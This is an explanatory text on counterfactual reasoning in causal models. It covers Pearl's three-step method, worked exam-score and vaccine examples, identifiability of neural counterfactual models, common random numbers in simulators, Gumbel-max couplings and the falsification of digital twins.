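Some statisticians have concluded that we should stop asking such questions. In 2000 Philip Dawid called them "metaphysical" and argued for restricting causal analysis to the effects of interventions. He also doubts that each patient has a fixed response, which is a separate objection. *Causal Structure Learning* (Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen, 2017) describes the difficulty in terms of noise. We can never observe a unit's noise under two different interventions at once, so any statement about how the two are related is untestable in principle. The methods the paper reviews for learning causal diagrams from data work without such statements.

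De Lara accepts that the choice of coupling is arbitrary and unfalsifiable, but thinks we still need one. Definitions of harm, credit and fairness to an individual depend on what would have happened otherwise. He therefore wants analysts to state their choice openly and keep it separate from the part of the model that experiments can test.

Pearl replies that claims about Joe do have consequences we could test, although not on Joe. He asks what percentage of the survivors in the untreated arm would die if we now gave them the treatment. He leaves it as an exercise to prove that this percentage equals Q, and the proof is short if we use the response types.

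The untreated survivors, shown in the first column of the response-type table, make up half of the untreated arm. They are the patients who die only if treated, with share h, and those who live either way, with share 1/2 − h. If they had been treated, the first group would have died and the second would have lived. The proportion who would have died is therefore h divided by 1/2, or 2h, which equals Q.

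Model 1 therefore implies that none of the survivors will die when treated, and model 2 implies that all of them will. If a fifth of the survivors died, we would conclude that a fifth of the patients who died under treatment would have recovered without it.

The two percentages are equal because of the particular numbers in Joe's trial. In general, Q is h divided by the death rate with treatment, while the proportion of untreated survivors who die when treated is h divided by the *survival* rate without treatment. These are the same only if the two death rates add up to 1. With death rates of 20 per cent with treatment and 30 per cent without, the denominators are 0.2 and 0.7, so Q is 3.5 times the proportion we observe. If 2 per cent of the untreated survivors died when treated, Q would be 7 per cent.

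This seems to contradict Shpitser and Pearl's claim that no experiment can reveal this quantity, the percentage of deaths among treated people that could have been avoided. The difference is that the follow-up study treats people at a later time, and Pearl assumes that each person's response persists, so someone who would have died if treated in January would also die if treated in June. In model 2, this means that a patient's U_2 has the same value on both occasions. Holland's light switch relies on the same assumption. In the first section, a man who takes a pill in March and again in June counted as two units, and persistence means that the two units have the same noise term.

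The follow-up study cannot test this assumption by itself. Suppose half of the survivors die when they are treated. If responses persist, h is 1/4 and Q is 1/2. But U_2 might reflect passing circumstances, such as whether the patient has a cold that week, and take a new value each time. Half of the survivors would then die whichever of Pearl's models was right, and we would learn nothing about Q.

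If all the survivors died, we could rule out that explanation, but others would remain. The treatment might have killed Joe too, as in model 2, or the illness might have left the survivors too weak to tolerate a treatment that would not have harmed them at the start. To decide between these, we would need medical knowledge, such as how the drug causes death and whether having had the illness makes that more likely.

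Pearl's reply is therefore most convincing for conditions that recur and do no lasting damage, such as migraine. Pearl notes that a counterfactual claim about such a condition translates directly into a prediction about future treatments. We can even test the claim on the same patient, by giving the drug during some attacks and withholding it during others. If the patient's attacks always pass within an hour with the drug and never without it, we have good reason to think that the drug ended the last one.

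It works less well for Joe, because the patients who survived without treatment may no longer have the illness he had, and giving them the drug once they are healthy would be a different experiment. An ethics committee would also be unlikely to approve a study designed to find out how many of them the drug kills.

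## How does a causal model work out the answer for one subject?

Pearl's two models of Joe's trial disagree about what would have happened to him, but each gives a definite answer. We can get such an answer from any structural causal model in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the noise terms using what we observed about the subject.
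2. Action: replace the equation for the variable we want to change with its new value.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the changed equations and the updated noise terms.

A simulation of an intervention skips the first step and draws the noise terms from the whole population. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) compare the three steps to explaining the past, altering history just enough to fit the hypothetical, and predicting the future from there.

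Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, write the calculation as a sum. Let e be the evidence, u one setting of all the noise terms, and Y_x(u) the outcome that the changed equations give for that setting. Then:

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ P(u | e), summed over every u for which Y_x(u) = y

If the noise terms are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. To find P(u | e), we discard every setting that would not have produced the evidence and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The patient who died in the invented hospital would also have died untreated at every remaining severity, so the sum for survival has no terms and is zero, as before.

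### A student's exam score

Pearl and colleagues work through an example with continuous variables. A school randomly assigns students to spend different amounts of time in an after-school programme. X is the time a student spends there, which they call encouragement, H is the amount of homework the student does, and Y is the exam score. All three are in standard deviations above the average, so a student with Y = 1 scored one standard deviation above it.

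X := U_X

H := 0.5X + U_H

Y := 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

The noise terms are independent of one another and average zero. One student has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored with H = 2? (The book calls this doubling his homework, although going from one standard deviation above average to two need not double the hours.)

In the abduction step, we solve the equations for his noise terms. U_X is 0.5, U_H is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and U_Y is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. We then replace the equation for homework with H := 2 and compute his score, which is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

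We could instead simulate the intervention for students with the same encouragement. Their U_Y averages zero, so their average score with H = 2 is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.15. The student's counterfactual score of 1.90 is higher by 0.75, which is his own U_Y. He did better in the exam than his encouragement and homework would predict, perhaps because he stays calm under pressure, and we assume that he would have had the same advantage if he had done more homework. The simulation averages over students with and without that advantage.

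His U_Y of 0.75 is also unusually high. Exam scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the equations imply a standard deviation of about 0.26 for U_Y, which puts him nearly three standard deviations above average. If U_Y follows a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 400 of the simulated students would score 1.90 or more.

We could have found his score without working out the noise terms. In this model, one more unit of homework adds 0.4 to every student's score, so his would rise from 1.5 to 1.90. Pearl and colleagues prove a general version of this shortcut for linear models. We start with the best estimate of the outcome given the evidence, then add the average effect of moving the treatment from its estimated actual value to the hypothetical one.

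The shortcut requires only an average effect, which a trial can measure. It works because the linear equations assume the effect is the same for everyone. This assumption excludes the possibility in Joe's trial that the treatment kills some patients and saves others.

### One student, or everyone with the same record

The student's record fixes all three of his noise terms, so 1.90 is about him alone, provided the equations are right. With less evidence, we can only give an average over all students who match that evidence.

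Suppose we know his score of 1.5 but not his encouragement or homework. If the noise terms follow bell curves, students with that score have an average H of 1.125. With H = 2, they would have scored 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 1.125) = 1.85 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. This answer is the same for every student who scored 1.5. Each of them would have had one definite score, but we can't work out his because we don't know which of these students he is.

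Partial evidence also complicates the calculation. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) point out in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that noise terms that were independent can become dependent after we update them. For example, if we know the student's encouragement and score but not his homework, we can infer only that 0.4U_H + U_Y = 1.05. The more of his score we attribute to extra homework, the less we can attribute to U_Y. A program that drew the two noise terms independently from their updated distributions would include students who could not have scored 1.5.

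### When abduction changes nothing

Suppose we know only the student's encouragement. We can then work out his U_X but learn nothing about U_Y, so our best estimate of his score with H = 2 is 1.15, the same as in the simulation. In general, if the action would not have affected any of the evidence, the three steps give the same answer as simulating the intervention for people with the same features. Age and sex are evidence of this kind, as is anything else settled before the treatment.

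Even when the evidence doesn't include the variable we are changing, the answer doesn't always reduce to an ordinary interventional one, as an example from Pearl and colleagues shows. Karvanen and colleagues' broader claim that it always does is therefore not quite right. In the example, a worker's skill depends on college and work experience, and her salary depends only on her skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that college and experience each add one point of skill, that half of all workers went to college and half have experience, independently of each other, and that each point is worth £20,000 a year.

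A worker with one point of skill would earn £30,000 on average if she had gone to college. Half of the workers with one point did go to college, and they would still earn £20,000. The other half got their point from experience, so with college as well they would earn £40,000. If we instead simulate sending everyone to college and keep the workers who end up with one point, all of them earn £20,000. This is the wrong answer because college raises skill, so the workers who got their point from experience now have more than one and are left out. The physician made the same mistake when she matched her patient's fever in a simulation without the drug.

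The three steps also assume that the action leaves the noise terms unchanged. If extra homework had kept the student up late before the exam, his U_Y would have been lower and 1.90 would be too high.

The timing of the hypothetical action also matters. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen imagine a patient who gets worse on treatment A, which suggests that he has a rare condition that treatment B would have cured if he had received it instead. But treatment A may since have changed his condition, so B may not cure him now.

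### Twin networks

Storing the updated probability of every combination of noise terms can take a lot of memory in a large model. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes a method that Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994 to make the calculation easier. They drew two copies of the model's variables, one for what happened and one for the hypothetical, connected both to the same noise terms, and called the result a twin network.

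For the student, the first copy contains X, H and Y, and the second contains X\*, H\* and Y\*. The noise term U_Y has arrows to both Y and Y\*. We enter his record in the first copy, set H\* to 2 in the second, and work out the value of Y\*. We learn about U_Y from his actual score and use that information to infer his hypothetical score.

The first copy can have one unit of homework and the second two without contradiction. As long as the observation and the intervention are on separate copies, we can calculate the answer with the methods we would use for an intervention, as *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) explains. The answer is the same as with the three steps because, as *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) shows, what we learn about the unobserved variables in the actual world becomes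 our starting point for the hypothetical one.

A twin network is larger than the original model and can be harder to work with, but only up to a limit. The time that standard exact methods take can grow exponentially with a network's treewidth, a measure of how densely interconnected it is. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that if the original network has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1.

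We can often simplify the network further by merging variables that must have the same value in both copies. The student's encouragement would have been the same whatever homework he did, so X and X\* can be a single variable. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) merges variables this way to speed up calculations in a model of diseases and symptoms.

To draw a twin network, we have to decide what the actual and hypothetical worlds have in common. In Pearl's version they share all the noise terms. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) argues that no choice is right in every context, and that the choice is "a matter of imagination rather than science". In one example, companies' decisions have damaged people's health. The paper suggests comparing these people with healthier people who live equally long, even though the decisions may also have affected how long the harmed people lived.

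### When the noise cannot be solved for

We could solve for the student's noise terms because there were three of them and three equations. Suppose that students also differ in how much they gain from homework, and that those who gain more also do more of it. Let W stand for this unrecorded difference, and change two of the equations:

H := 0.5X + W + U_H

Y := 0.7X + (0.4 + W)H + U_Y

From the student's record, we now know only that W + U_H = 0.75 and W + U_Y = 0.75. With H = 2 he would have scored 1.90 + W, but we don't know W.

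Rejection sampling would not help, because a simulated student would almost never have exactly the same homework and score. Karvanen and colleagues designed an algorithm that makes every simulated student match. For this example, it would work as follows:

1. Draw many candidate values of W from its distribution in the population.
2. For each candidate, find the value of U_H that gives H = 1, and weight the candidate by how probable that value is.
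3. Draw a new set of candidates from the old ones, in proportion to their weights. Likely candidates are copied several times, and unlikely ones tend to disappear.
4. Repeat the weighting and redrawing for the exam score, using U_Y.
5. Set H to 2 and compute the score for each remaining candidate.

A candidate with W = 0.5 must have U_H and U_Y both equal to 0.25, and one with W = −0.5 must have both equal to 1.25. The second is much less likely if U_H and U_Y follow bell curves centred on zero. If W, U_H and U_Y all have the same bell curve, the average W among the remaining candidates is 0.5. The student would therefore have scored 2.40 on average, but even with his full record, this is an average over everyone who shares that record.

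Statisticians call this kind of algorithm a particle filter, and they call the candidates particles. When the evidence is yes-or-no, such as whether the student passed, the algorithm keeps the candidates that match the evidence and draws from them.

Monte Carlo simulation is a method of computation, so it can answer third-level questions too, as long as it draws the noise terms from the updated distribution.

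The algorithm requires a fully known model, including the distributions of the noise terms. Each variable must have its own noise term, and any continuous variable in the evidence must always rise with its noise term. Otherwise, several noise values could match the same observation.

Karvanen and colleagues tested the algorithm on random linear models whose exact answers they could calculate. With five variables and one piece of evidence, 1,000 candidates were usually enough for a good approximation. With fifty variables and nine pieces of evidence, repeated redrawing left so many copies that only 4 per cent of the final candidates were distinct. With 1,000 candidates, the candidates' standard deviation averaged 38 per cent of the correct value, so the answer would have looked far more certain than it was. With a million candidates, this average rose to 95 per cent, and each run took about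 two minutes.

### Unequal spread

We rarely know the full model, and small changes to the equations can greatly change the answer. Wouter van Amsterdam (2021), in *The difference between intervention and counterfactuals*, gives an example of a model that gets the average effect of a treatment exactly right but is badly wrong about a patient.

In his randomised trial, untreated patients have an average outcome of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Treated patients have an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5. One treated patient has an outcome of 15. What would this patient's outcome have been without the treatment?

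Suppose the researchers fit a standard linear regression, which assumes that outcomes are equally spread in both arms. They correctly estimate that the treatment adds 9 on average. The patient is 5 points above the treated average, so they conclude that without treatment he would have been 5 points above the untreated average, with an outcome of 6. That is 50 standard deviations above the untreated average, so practically no untreated patient would have such an outcome.

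A better model allows for the difference in spread. The patient's outcome is two standard deviations above the treated average, so without treatment it would have been two standard deviations above the untreated average, which is 1.2.

The trial's data rule out the first model, because the two arms have different spreads. However, they don't prove that 1.2 is correct. As with Alice and her drug doses, we could reverse the sign of the noise in one arm without changing the data. The patient's untreated outcome would then have been 0.8, two standard deviations below the untreated average. The choice between 1.2 and 0.8 hardly matters in this trial, because almost all untreated patients have outcomes between 0.7 and 1.3. If the untreated arm had been as spread out as the treated one, the two answers would have been 6 and −4.

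### Models that learn the equations from data

Researchers also train neural networks to replace the equations. Each network receives a variable's direct causes and a random input as the noise term, and learns to reproduce the patterns in the data. We can then use the networks for abduction, action and prediction.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman warn that such a model can reproduce the data perfectly and still give wrong counterfactuals, even if the researchers know the causal diagram and no unrecorded factor influences both cause and outcome. In their example, a coin toss decides whether T is 0 or 1, and U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two models both set Y to U when T = 1, but when T = 0, one sets Y to U − 1 and the other sets it to −U.

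In both models, Y is uniformly distributed between −1 and 0 when T = 0, so they fit any data set equally well. But for someone with T = 0 and Y = −0.2, the first model gives an outcome of 0.8 under T = 1, and the second gives 0.2. Training a network to fit the data doesn't favor either model.

To choose between such models, we need assumptions about how the noise works. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study models in which, once we know a variable's direct causes, each value of the noise gives a different outcome and each outcome comes from exactly one value of the noise. They call these models bijective. Two common types are:

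- Additive-noise models, such as the student's original equations, where the noise adds the same amount whatever the causes are.
- Location-scale models, such as van Amsterdam's better model, where the causes can also change how spread out the outcomes are.

In a bijective model, we can recover the noise exactly from a complete record. Bijectivity alone does not make the counterfactual identified, since both of Pearl's models of Joe's trial are bijective. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that, when the outcome is a single number, the data determine the counterfactual under two further conditions. The noise must be independent of the causes, and the outcome must either rise with the noise for every value of the causes or fall with it for every value. Pearl's model 2 breaks the second condition, because the gene kills treated patients and saves untreated ones.

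For continuous outcomes, these conditions mean that everyone has the same rank with treatment as without it. Van Amsterdam's patient was at about the 98th percentile of treated patients, so without treatment he would have been at about the 98th percentile of untreated patients, where the outcome is again 1.2. We can get this answer from the trial data without writing an equation.

Two models can use different scales for the noise and still give the same counterfactuals, as long as the conversion between the scales is the same for treated and untreated patients. For example, one model might measure severity from 1 to 10 and the other from 10 to 100. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a neural method for predicting counterfactuals, uses this fact to prove that the individual outcome is identified under its assumptions. The models with U − 1 and −U disagree because no single conversion works for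 both values of T.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also cover cases where an unrecorded factor influences both cause and outcome. One option is an instrument, which affects the outcome only through the cause and is independent of the noise. The instrument must strongly influence the cause and take at least as many values as the cause, and the outcome must still always rise or always fall with the noise. Another option is to record variables that explain all the dependence between the cause and the noise. If the distribution of the noise varies enough with those variables, a bijective model is sufficient, and the outcome no longer has to always rise or always fall with the noise.

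### Which way does the noise push?

Knowing how the mechanism works is the best support for these assumptions. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply their method to video streaming, where an algorithm chooses the quality of each few seconds of video. They want to know how fast a download would have been at a different quality. The noise is the unrecorded capacity of the slowest link in the network. More capacity means a faster download at any quality, so the outcome always rises with the noise.

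In a simulator that could supply the true answers, the method's mean squared error was between 4 and 10 per cent of the error from assuming that the chosen quality makes no difference to download speed.

Other mechanisms can change direction. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, note that when a robot touches an object, the same small disturbance can push the object in opposite directions depending on the point of contact. They built a model that allows for these reversals. On simulated mechanisms that reversed abruptly, its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a model that assumed a single direction. When there were no reversals, both errors were close to zero.

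Their theory is less helpful when we don't know whether a mechanism reverses. It requires that, for every model that fits the data, the conversion between its noise and the true model's noise is the same in every context. This is very close to requiring that all these models give the same counterfactuals, which is what the theory is supposed to establish.

### More than one dimension of noise

The problem is worse when several noise terms feed into one variable, as they would for an image. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman imagine two independent noise terms with the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that keeps its shape when rotated. So we can take any model with this noise, rotate the noise for some values of the cause but not for others, and get a second model that fits the data equally well. The two models give different counterfactuals unless the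 rotation leaves the outcome unchanged.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, rule out such rotations by extending the idea of a single direction to several dimensions. In their models, moving the noise in some direction never moves the outcome in the opposite direction. They prove that, under certain conditions on the distributions, only one such model fits the data for a given noise distribution.

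In one test, a program saw a single point on an ellipse and had to predict the others. An earlier bijective method had an average error of 607 per cent when the noise was independent of the cause, and the new method's error was below 1 per cent.

They also used the method to alter chest X-rays, for example to show how a patient's scan would look if he were older. Nobody has the true image to compare with, so they ran indirect checks, such as whether undoing a change restores the original scan. They warn that passing these checks is not evidence that the counterfactuals are right. A model that wrongly reverses the noise could pass the undoing check, because reversing the noise a second time brings back the original scan.

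Some researchers accept that their models aren't identified and argue that the errors may be small enough to tolerate. *CEPAE* (2026), which presents a method for time series, takes this position and leaves users to decide how much error is tolerable. To decide, they would need to know how large the error could be, but they can measure it directly only where the true counterfactuals are known, as in a simulation.

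Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to estimate from the data how uncertain a counterfactual answer is. After training one model, they train a second to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first as much as possible about counterfactuals. If the second model can't disagree without fitting the data less well, the answer is probably identified. They found this result when they tested a model with one noise term, in which the outcome always rose with the noise.

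In a test with two noise terms, however, the average squared disagreement between the models could be about as large as the average squared difference between the actual and counterfactual outcomes. In the worst case, the trained model would have been no more accurate than assuming that the change would have made no difference to anyone.

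## Can a simulator answer the question by reusing the same random numbers?

To answer a counterfactual question, we have to keep a subject's noise terms fixed while we change one thing. Computer simulations seem well suited to this because their noise terms are random numbers that a program can reuse. Modellers often compare two policies this way, using a method called common random numbers. They run the model with and without the intervention, using the same random numbers both times, and take the difference between the results.

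Its usual purpose is to make estimates more precise. Suppose we run M pairs, where Y_0 is the outcome without the intervention and Y_1 the outcome with it, and average the differences. The variance of that average is:

[Var(Y_1) + Var(Y_0) − 2 Cov(Y_1, Y_0)] / M

The covariance is positive if runs with a high outcome under one policy also tend to have a high outcome under the other. It is zero when the two runs use separate random numbers and usually positive when they share them, because an unlucky cluster of cases at the start of a simulated epidemic then appears in both runs. The effect of that cluster cancels out when we subtract one outcome from the other.

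Each pair of runs also looks like a unit-level counterfactual, since it gives both outcomes for the same simulated person with the same random numbers. To learn about someone who fell ill, we can keep only the pairs in which the simulated person fell ill in the first run, which amounts to abduction. We then look at what happened in the second run.

### Why reusing a seed is not enough

A random number generator starts from a number called a seed and produces a long, fixed list of numbers that look random. Whenever the program needs a random draw, it takes the next number on the list. Modellers usually reuse random numbers by giving the same seed to the runs with and without the intervention. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows that this fails once the intervention changes how many draws the program takes.

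They illustrate this with a placebo vaccine in an agent-based model. The program draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine protects them. It never does, so the epidemic should be the same as without the vaccine. But each check uses up a number, so later events get different numbers than in the run without the vaccine. People then recover on different days and infect different contacts.

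Vaccines that work cause the same problem. In another of their examples, two people's infections have no effect on each other, and only person 1 is offered the vaccine. Suppose that each person has an infection risk of 0.3 and that the vaccine lowers person 1's risk to 0.1. A person catches the infection if their draw is below their risk, and the program then takes another draw to decide how long their symptoms take to appear. The list of random numbers begins 0.2, 0.6, 0.05.

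| Draw | Without the vaccine | With person 1 vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Person 1 catches the infection | Person 1 stays healthy |
| 0.6 | Sets when person 1's symptoms appear | Person 2 stays healthy |
| 0.05 | Person 2 catches the infection | Not yet used |

Person 2 stayed healthy only because person 1 no longer needed a second draw. Comparing the two runs, we would wrongly conclude that vaccinating person 1 protected person 2. Buffalo and colleagues say that the program has a different causal structure from the scientific model, with an extra path from person 1's infection to person 2's.

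Each run is still a fair sample of what could happen under its own policy, so with enough seeds we would get the right average effect. But we can't predict how much pairing the runs will improve precision. The covariance can even be negative, which makes the estimate less precise than if we had used separate random numbers. We also can't compare the same person across the two runs, because the random numbers that apply to them may have changed along with the policy.

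### Tying each draw to an event

To fix this, Buffalo and colleagues propose a requirement they call execution invariance. If two runs have the same seed and an event occurs in both, the event must get the same random number in each, whatever happened before it.

A program can meet this requirement by calculating each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2, day 5", instead of taking the next number on a list. Person 2's draw is then the same whether or not person 1 falls ill. Programmers have already built suitable random number generators for computers that do many calculations at once. Of the two that Buffalo and colleagues discuss, one is about 5 per cent faster than a widely used ordinary generator and the other takes about twice as long, not counting the time to compute the labels.

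If we leave the day out of the labels, a person gets the same draw every day, so chance that should vary daily becomes a lifelong susceptibility. If we include something the intervention affects, such as the current number of cases, the draws again differ between runs.

Numbering people in order of birth also causes trouble. If a vaccine saves a woman who then has a child, everyone born later gets a different number than in the run without the vaccine. Buffalo and colleagues suggest identifying children by their parent and their place among their siblings. That woman's child still exists only in the run with the vaccine, so there is nothing in the other run to compare the child's illnesses with.

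We can check the program by adding a placebo. If any outcome changes, the program is not execution-invariant. A program that passes this check could still fail in other situations.

An older approach gives each class of events, such as births or infections, its own list of random numbers. Preventing an infection then doesn't immediately shift the draws for births, but it can still shift the draws for later infections. Labelling every event avoids this. Buffalo and colleagues do not measure how much precision labelling adds, but it should add more when an intervention affects fewer people, because more of the noise cancels out.

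### What counts as the same event?

Choosing the labels means deciding which events in the two runs are the same event. Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can make this decision for us. Suppose a patient caught an infection from a nurse during an appointment, and under a different policy another nurse would have seen her. The risk of infection is 0.3 with either nurse.

If we label the event by the patient and the appointment, she gets the same draw with the second nurse, so she would still have caught the infection. If we label it by the patient and the nurse, she gets a new draw and would have caught it with probability 0.3. The two dealers in the die game differ in the same way, since the first would have rolled the same number whatever the player guessed and the second would have rolled again.

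Labelling by appointment makes sense if the model already includes everything about the nurses that affects the risk. Buffalo and colleagues say that labelling by nurse instead leaves no valid counterfactual for this patient. The model still outputs 0.3, but that is the same answer we would give for a patient whose appointment had gone well.

### One vaccine, three answers

Even if we agree on which events are the same, we still have to decide how the random number determines the outcome. For example, suppose one exposure to a virus carries an infection risk of 0.3 without a vaccine and 0.1 with it. If an unvaccinated person was infected, would the vaccine have prevented it?

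We could write the simulator in three ways:

- **Shared draw:** Both runs use the same number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the person catches the infection if U is below the risk. We know that U was below 0.3. The vaccine would have prevented the infection if U was at least 0.1, which has a probability of 0.2/0.3, or 2/3.
- **Independent draws:** The second run uses a new number. The first infection tells us nothing about it, so the vaccine would have prevented the infection with probability 0.9.
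- **Opposed draws:** The second run uses 1 − U. Since U was below 0.3, 1 − U is above 0.7, and the vaccine would certainly have prevented the infection.

| | Shared | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected without the vaccine | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Infected with the vaccine | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Infected only without the vaccine | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| Infected only with the vaccine | 0% | 7% | 10% |
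| Chance that the vaccine would have prevented an infection | 2/3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Variance of the difference for one pair | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The three programs differ only in their coupling. The vaccine lowers the infection rate by 20 percentage points in all of them, so a trial could not determine which is right. Execution invariance doesn't determine it either, because a program with labelled draws could use U in one run and 1 − U in the other.

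The shared draw gives the most precise estimate of the average effect. With independent draws, we would need nearly twice as many pairs for the same precision. That is a good reason to share draws when estimating averages, but it isn't evidence that a real person's luck would be the same in both scenarios.

Buffalo and colleagues note that a shared draw lets us tell which infections in a simulation were preventable. To say the same about a real infection, we would need a reason to believe that the same draw applies with and without the vaccine. We might have one if U mostly represented how much virus the person breathed in, since a larger dose would make infection more likely in either case. The assumption would be harder to justify if the vaccine made some people more vulnerable, because a shared draw rules that out.

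### Three ways to simulate the same accidents

Simulators often produce a series of events over time, such as traffic accidents. *Peculiarities of Counterfactual Point Process Generation* (Großmann, Mukherjee and Vollmer, 2024) compares three standard methods for doing this. All three start from a rate, which is how likely an event is at each moment, and produce series with the same probabilities. But if we treat their random draws as noise terms, the methods give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

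Suppose a town averaged one accident a month, and over six months it had accidents after 1, 2, 4 and 5 months. What would have happened in those six months if a safer road had halved the rate?

The first method divides time into tiny steps and draws a random number for each step to decide whether an accident happens. Halving the rate removes each accident with probability 1/2 and leaves the timing of the others unchanged.

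The second method draws how much risk must build up to cause the next accident, then moves time forward until that much has built up. At half the rate this takes twice as long, so every gap between accidents doubles. The accidents would have happened after 2, 4, 8 and 10 months, and only the first two fall in the six-month period.

For someone hurt in the first accident, these answers are quite different. With the first method, there is an even chance that the accident would not have happened. With the second, it would have happened a month later. (Whether the same person would have been on the road is another matter.)

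The third method, thinning, generates candidate events at a fixed maximum rate and then randomly rejects some of them. If we keep the same maximum rate when we halve the accident rate, thinning gives the same answer as the first method. If we halve the maximum rate too, the candidates spread out and we reject the same ones as before, so thinning gives the same answer as the second method. The maximum rate is usually chosen just for computational convenience, yet it affects what we conclude about the accident. Großmann and colleagues acknowledge that this seems odd, and say it is reasonable only if the maximum rate and the rejected events represent something physical.

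Knowing how the events come about can help us choose a method. Großmann and colleagues simulated an outbreak in a network of 20 people. When they made the virus slightly less infectious, the same people infected each other in the same order but later, as in the second method. When they added five contacts between people, five people caught the virus earlier and through new routes of infection. They consider this closer to the first method, in which new events can appear.

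### More than two outcomes

With a yes-or-no outcome, a shared draw means that anyone who catches the infection at a low risk would also catch it at a higher one. How to share a draw is less obvious when there are several outcomes with no natural order. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model as a solution in 2019.

The model scores each possible outcome by adding the logarithm of its probability to a random number from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. With this distribution, each outcome occurs with exactly the probability the model gives it. For a counterfactual, we restrict the random numbers to values that would have produced the observed outcome, change the probabilities while keeping those numbers, and see which outcome now has the highest score.

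Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a change in probabilities can switch the actual outcome to another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor. With two outcomes, this means that an outcome that happened would still have happened if its probability had been higher. Großmann and colleagues describe the condition this way for any number of outcomes, but with three or more, an outcome whose probability rose can still be replaced by one whose probability rose by a larger factor.

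For example, suppose two treatments have these results:

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Survival with a disability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Full recovery | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Stability implies that anyone who recovered with A would also have recovered with B, because recovery has the highest ratio. Someone who survived A with a disability might have recovered with B, but would not have died with it.

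For a patient who died with A, the Gumbel-max model gives a 50 per cent probability that he would also have died with B, a 14 per cent probability that he would have survived with a disability and a 36 per cent probability that he would have recovered fully.

We could instead use one shared draw and rank the outcomes from worst to best. With A, patients die if the draw is below 0.2, survive with a disability if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and recover if it is higher. With B, the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.4. The man died with A, so his draw must have been below 0.2. With B, he would have had a 50 per cent chance of dying, a 50 per cent chance of surviving with a disability and no chance of a full recovery.

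Both models match the results of both treatments, and both satisfy counterfactual stability. That condition rules out some strange couplings but doesn't determine the answer. The ranked model seems more natural if the draw stands for how severe the illness was, while the Gumbel-max model treats the three outcomes as unordered alternatives.

Researchers have since used the Gumbel-max model to rerun the generation of text by language models. A language model gives a probability to every next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To ask how a reply would have read with a different prompt, we can change the prompt and keep the random numbers behind the original reply. With new random numbers, the reply might change even if the prompt stayed the same.

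With a language model, unlike in medicine, we may be able to look up the coupling, because the software that picks the tokens is the mechanism. If it uses Gumbel noise and we have the random numbers, we can work out exactly what the model would have written. If it picks tokens another way, the Gumbel-max answer may be wrong for that software. We also have to decide which tokens in the two replies correspond. If the new reply has an extra word near the start, reusing the random numbers in order gives every later word a draw that was used for a different word in the original.

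### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation designed to predict how something real, such as an aircraft or a patient, would respond to different actions. The name suggests that a patient's twin could show what would have happened to that patient under another treatment.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) set a more modest standard in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for patients with the same starting measurements, it gives the right distribution of outcomes under every possible series of treatments. They emphasise that such a twin need not predict the course of any particular patient's illness. Twins based on Pearl's two models of Joe's trial would both be interventionally correct, although they give completely different answers about Joe.

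Hospital records can't establish even this much, however many there are, because doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons nobody recorded. Cornish and colleagues therefore use the records to look for proof that a twin is wrong.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of a group of patients received a certain dose, and their heart rate afterwards averaged 100 beats per minute. We don't know what the other patients' heart rates would have been on that dose, but suppose they would have been between 60 and 140. If everyone had received the dose, the average would have been between 92 and 108. A twin that predicts an average of 115 must therefore be wrong, however the doctors chose who received the dose, while one that predicts 105 might be right.

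Cornish and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, setting aside 5 per cent to choose which predictions to test. They ran 1,442 tests and found errors in Pulse's predictions for 10 of the 14 measurements they examined. On average, Pulse underestimated skin temperature and blood chloride, and overestimated blood sodium and glucose.

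Simply comparing the twin's output with the records could have been misleading. In one pair of cases, the twin's bicarbonate levels were closer to the records where the test proved the twin wrong than where the twin might have been right.

If doctors had assigned treatments at random, the data could also show that a twin was interventionally correct, but not whether it was right about individuals. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) separates the claims about a twin that we can check from those that depend on its coupling.

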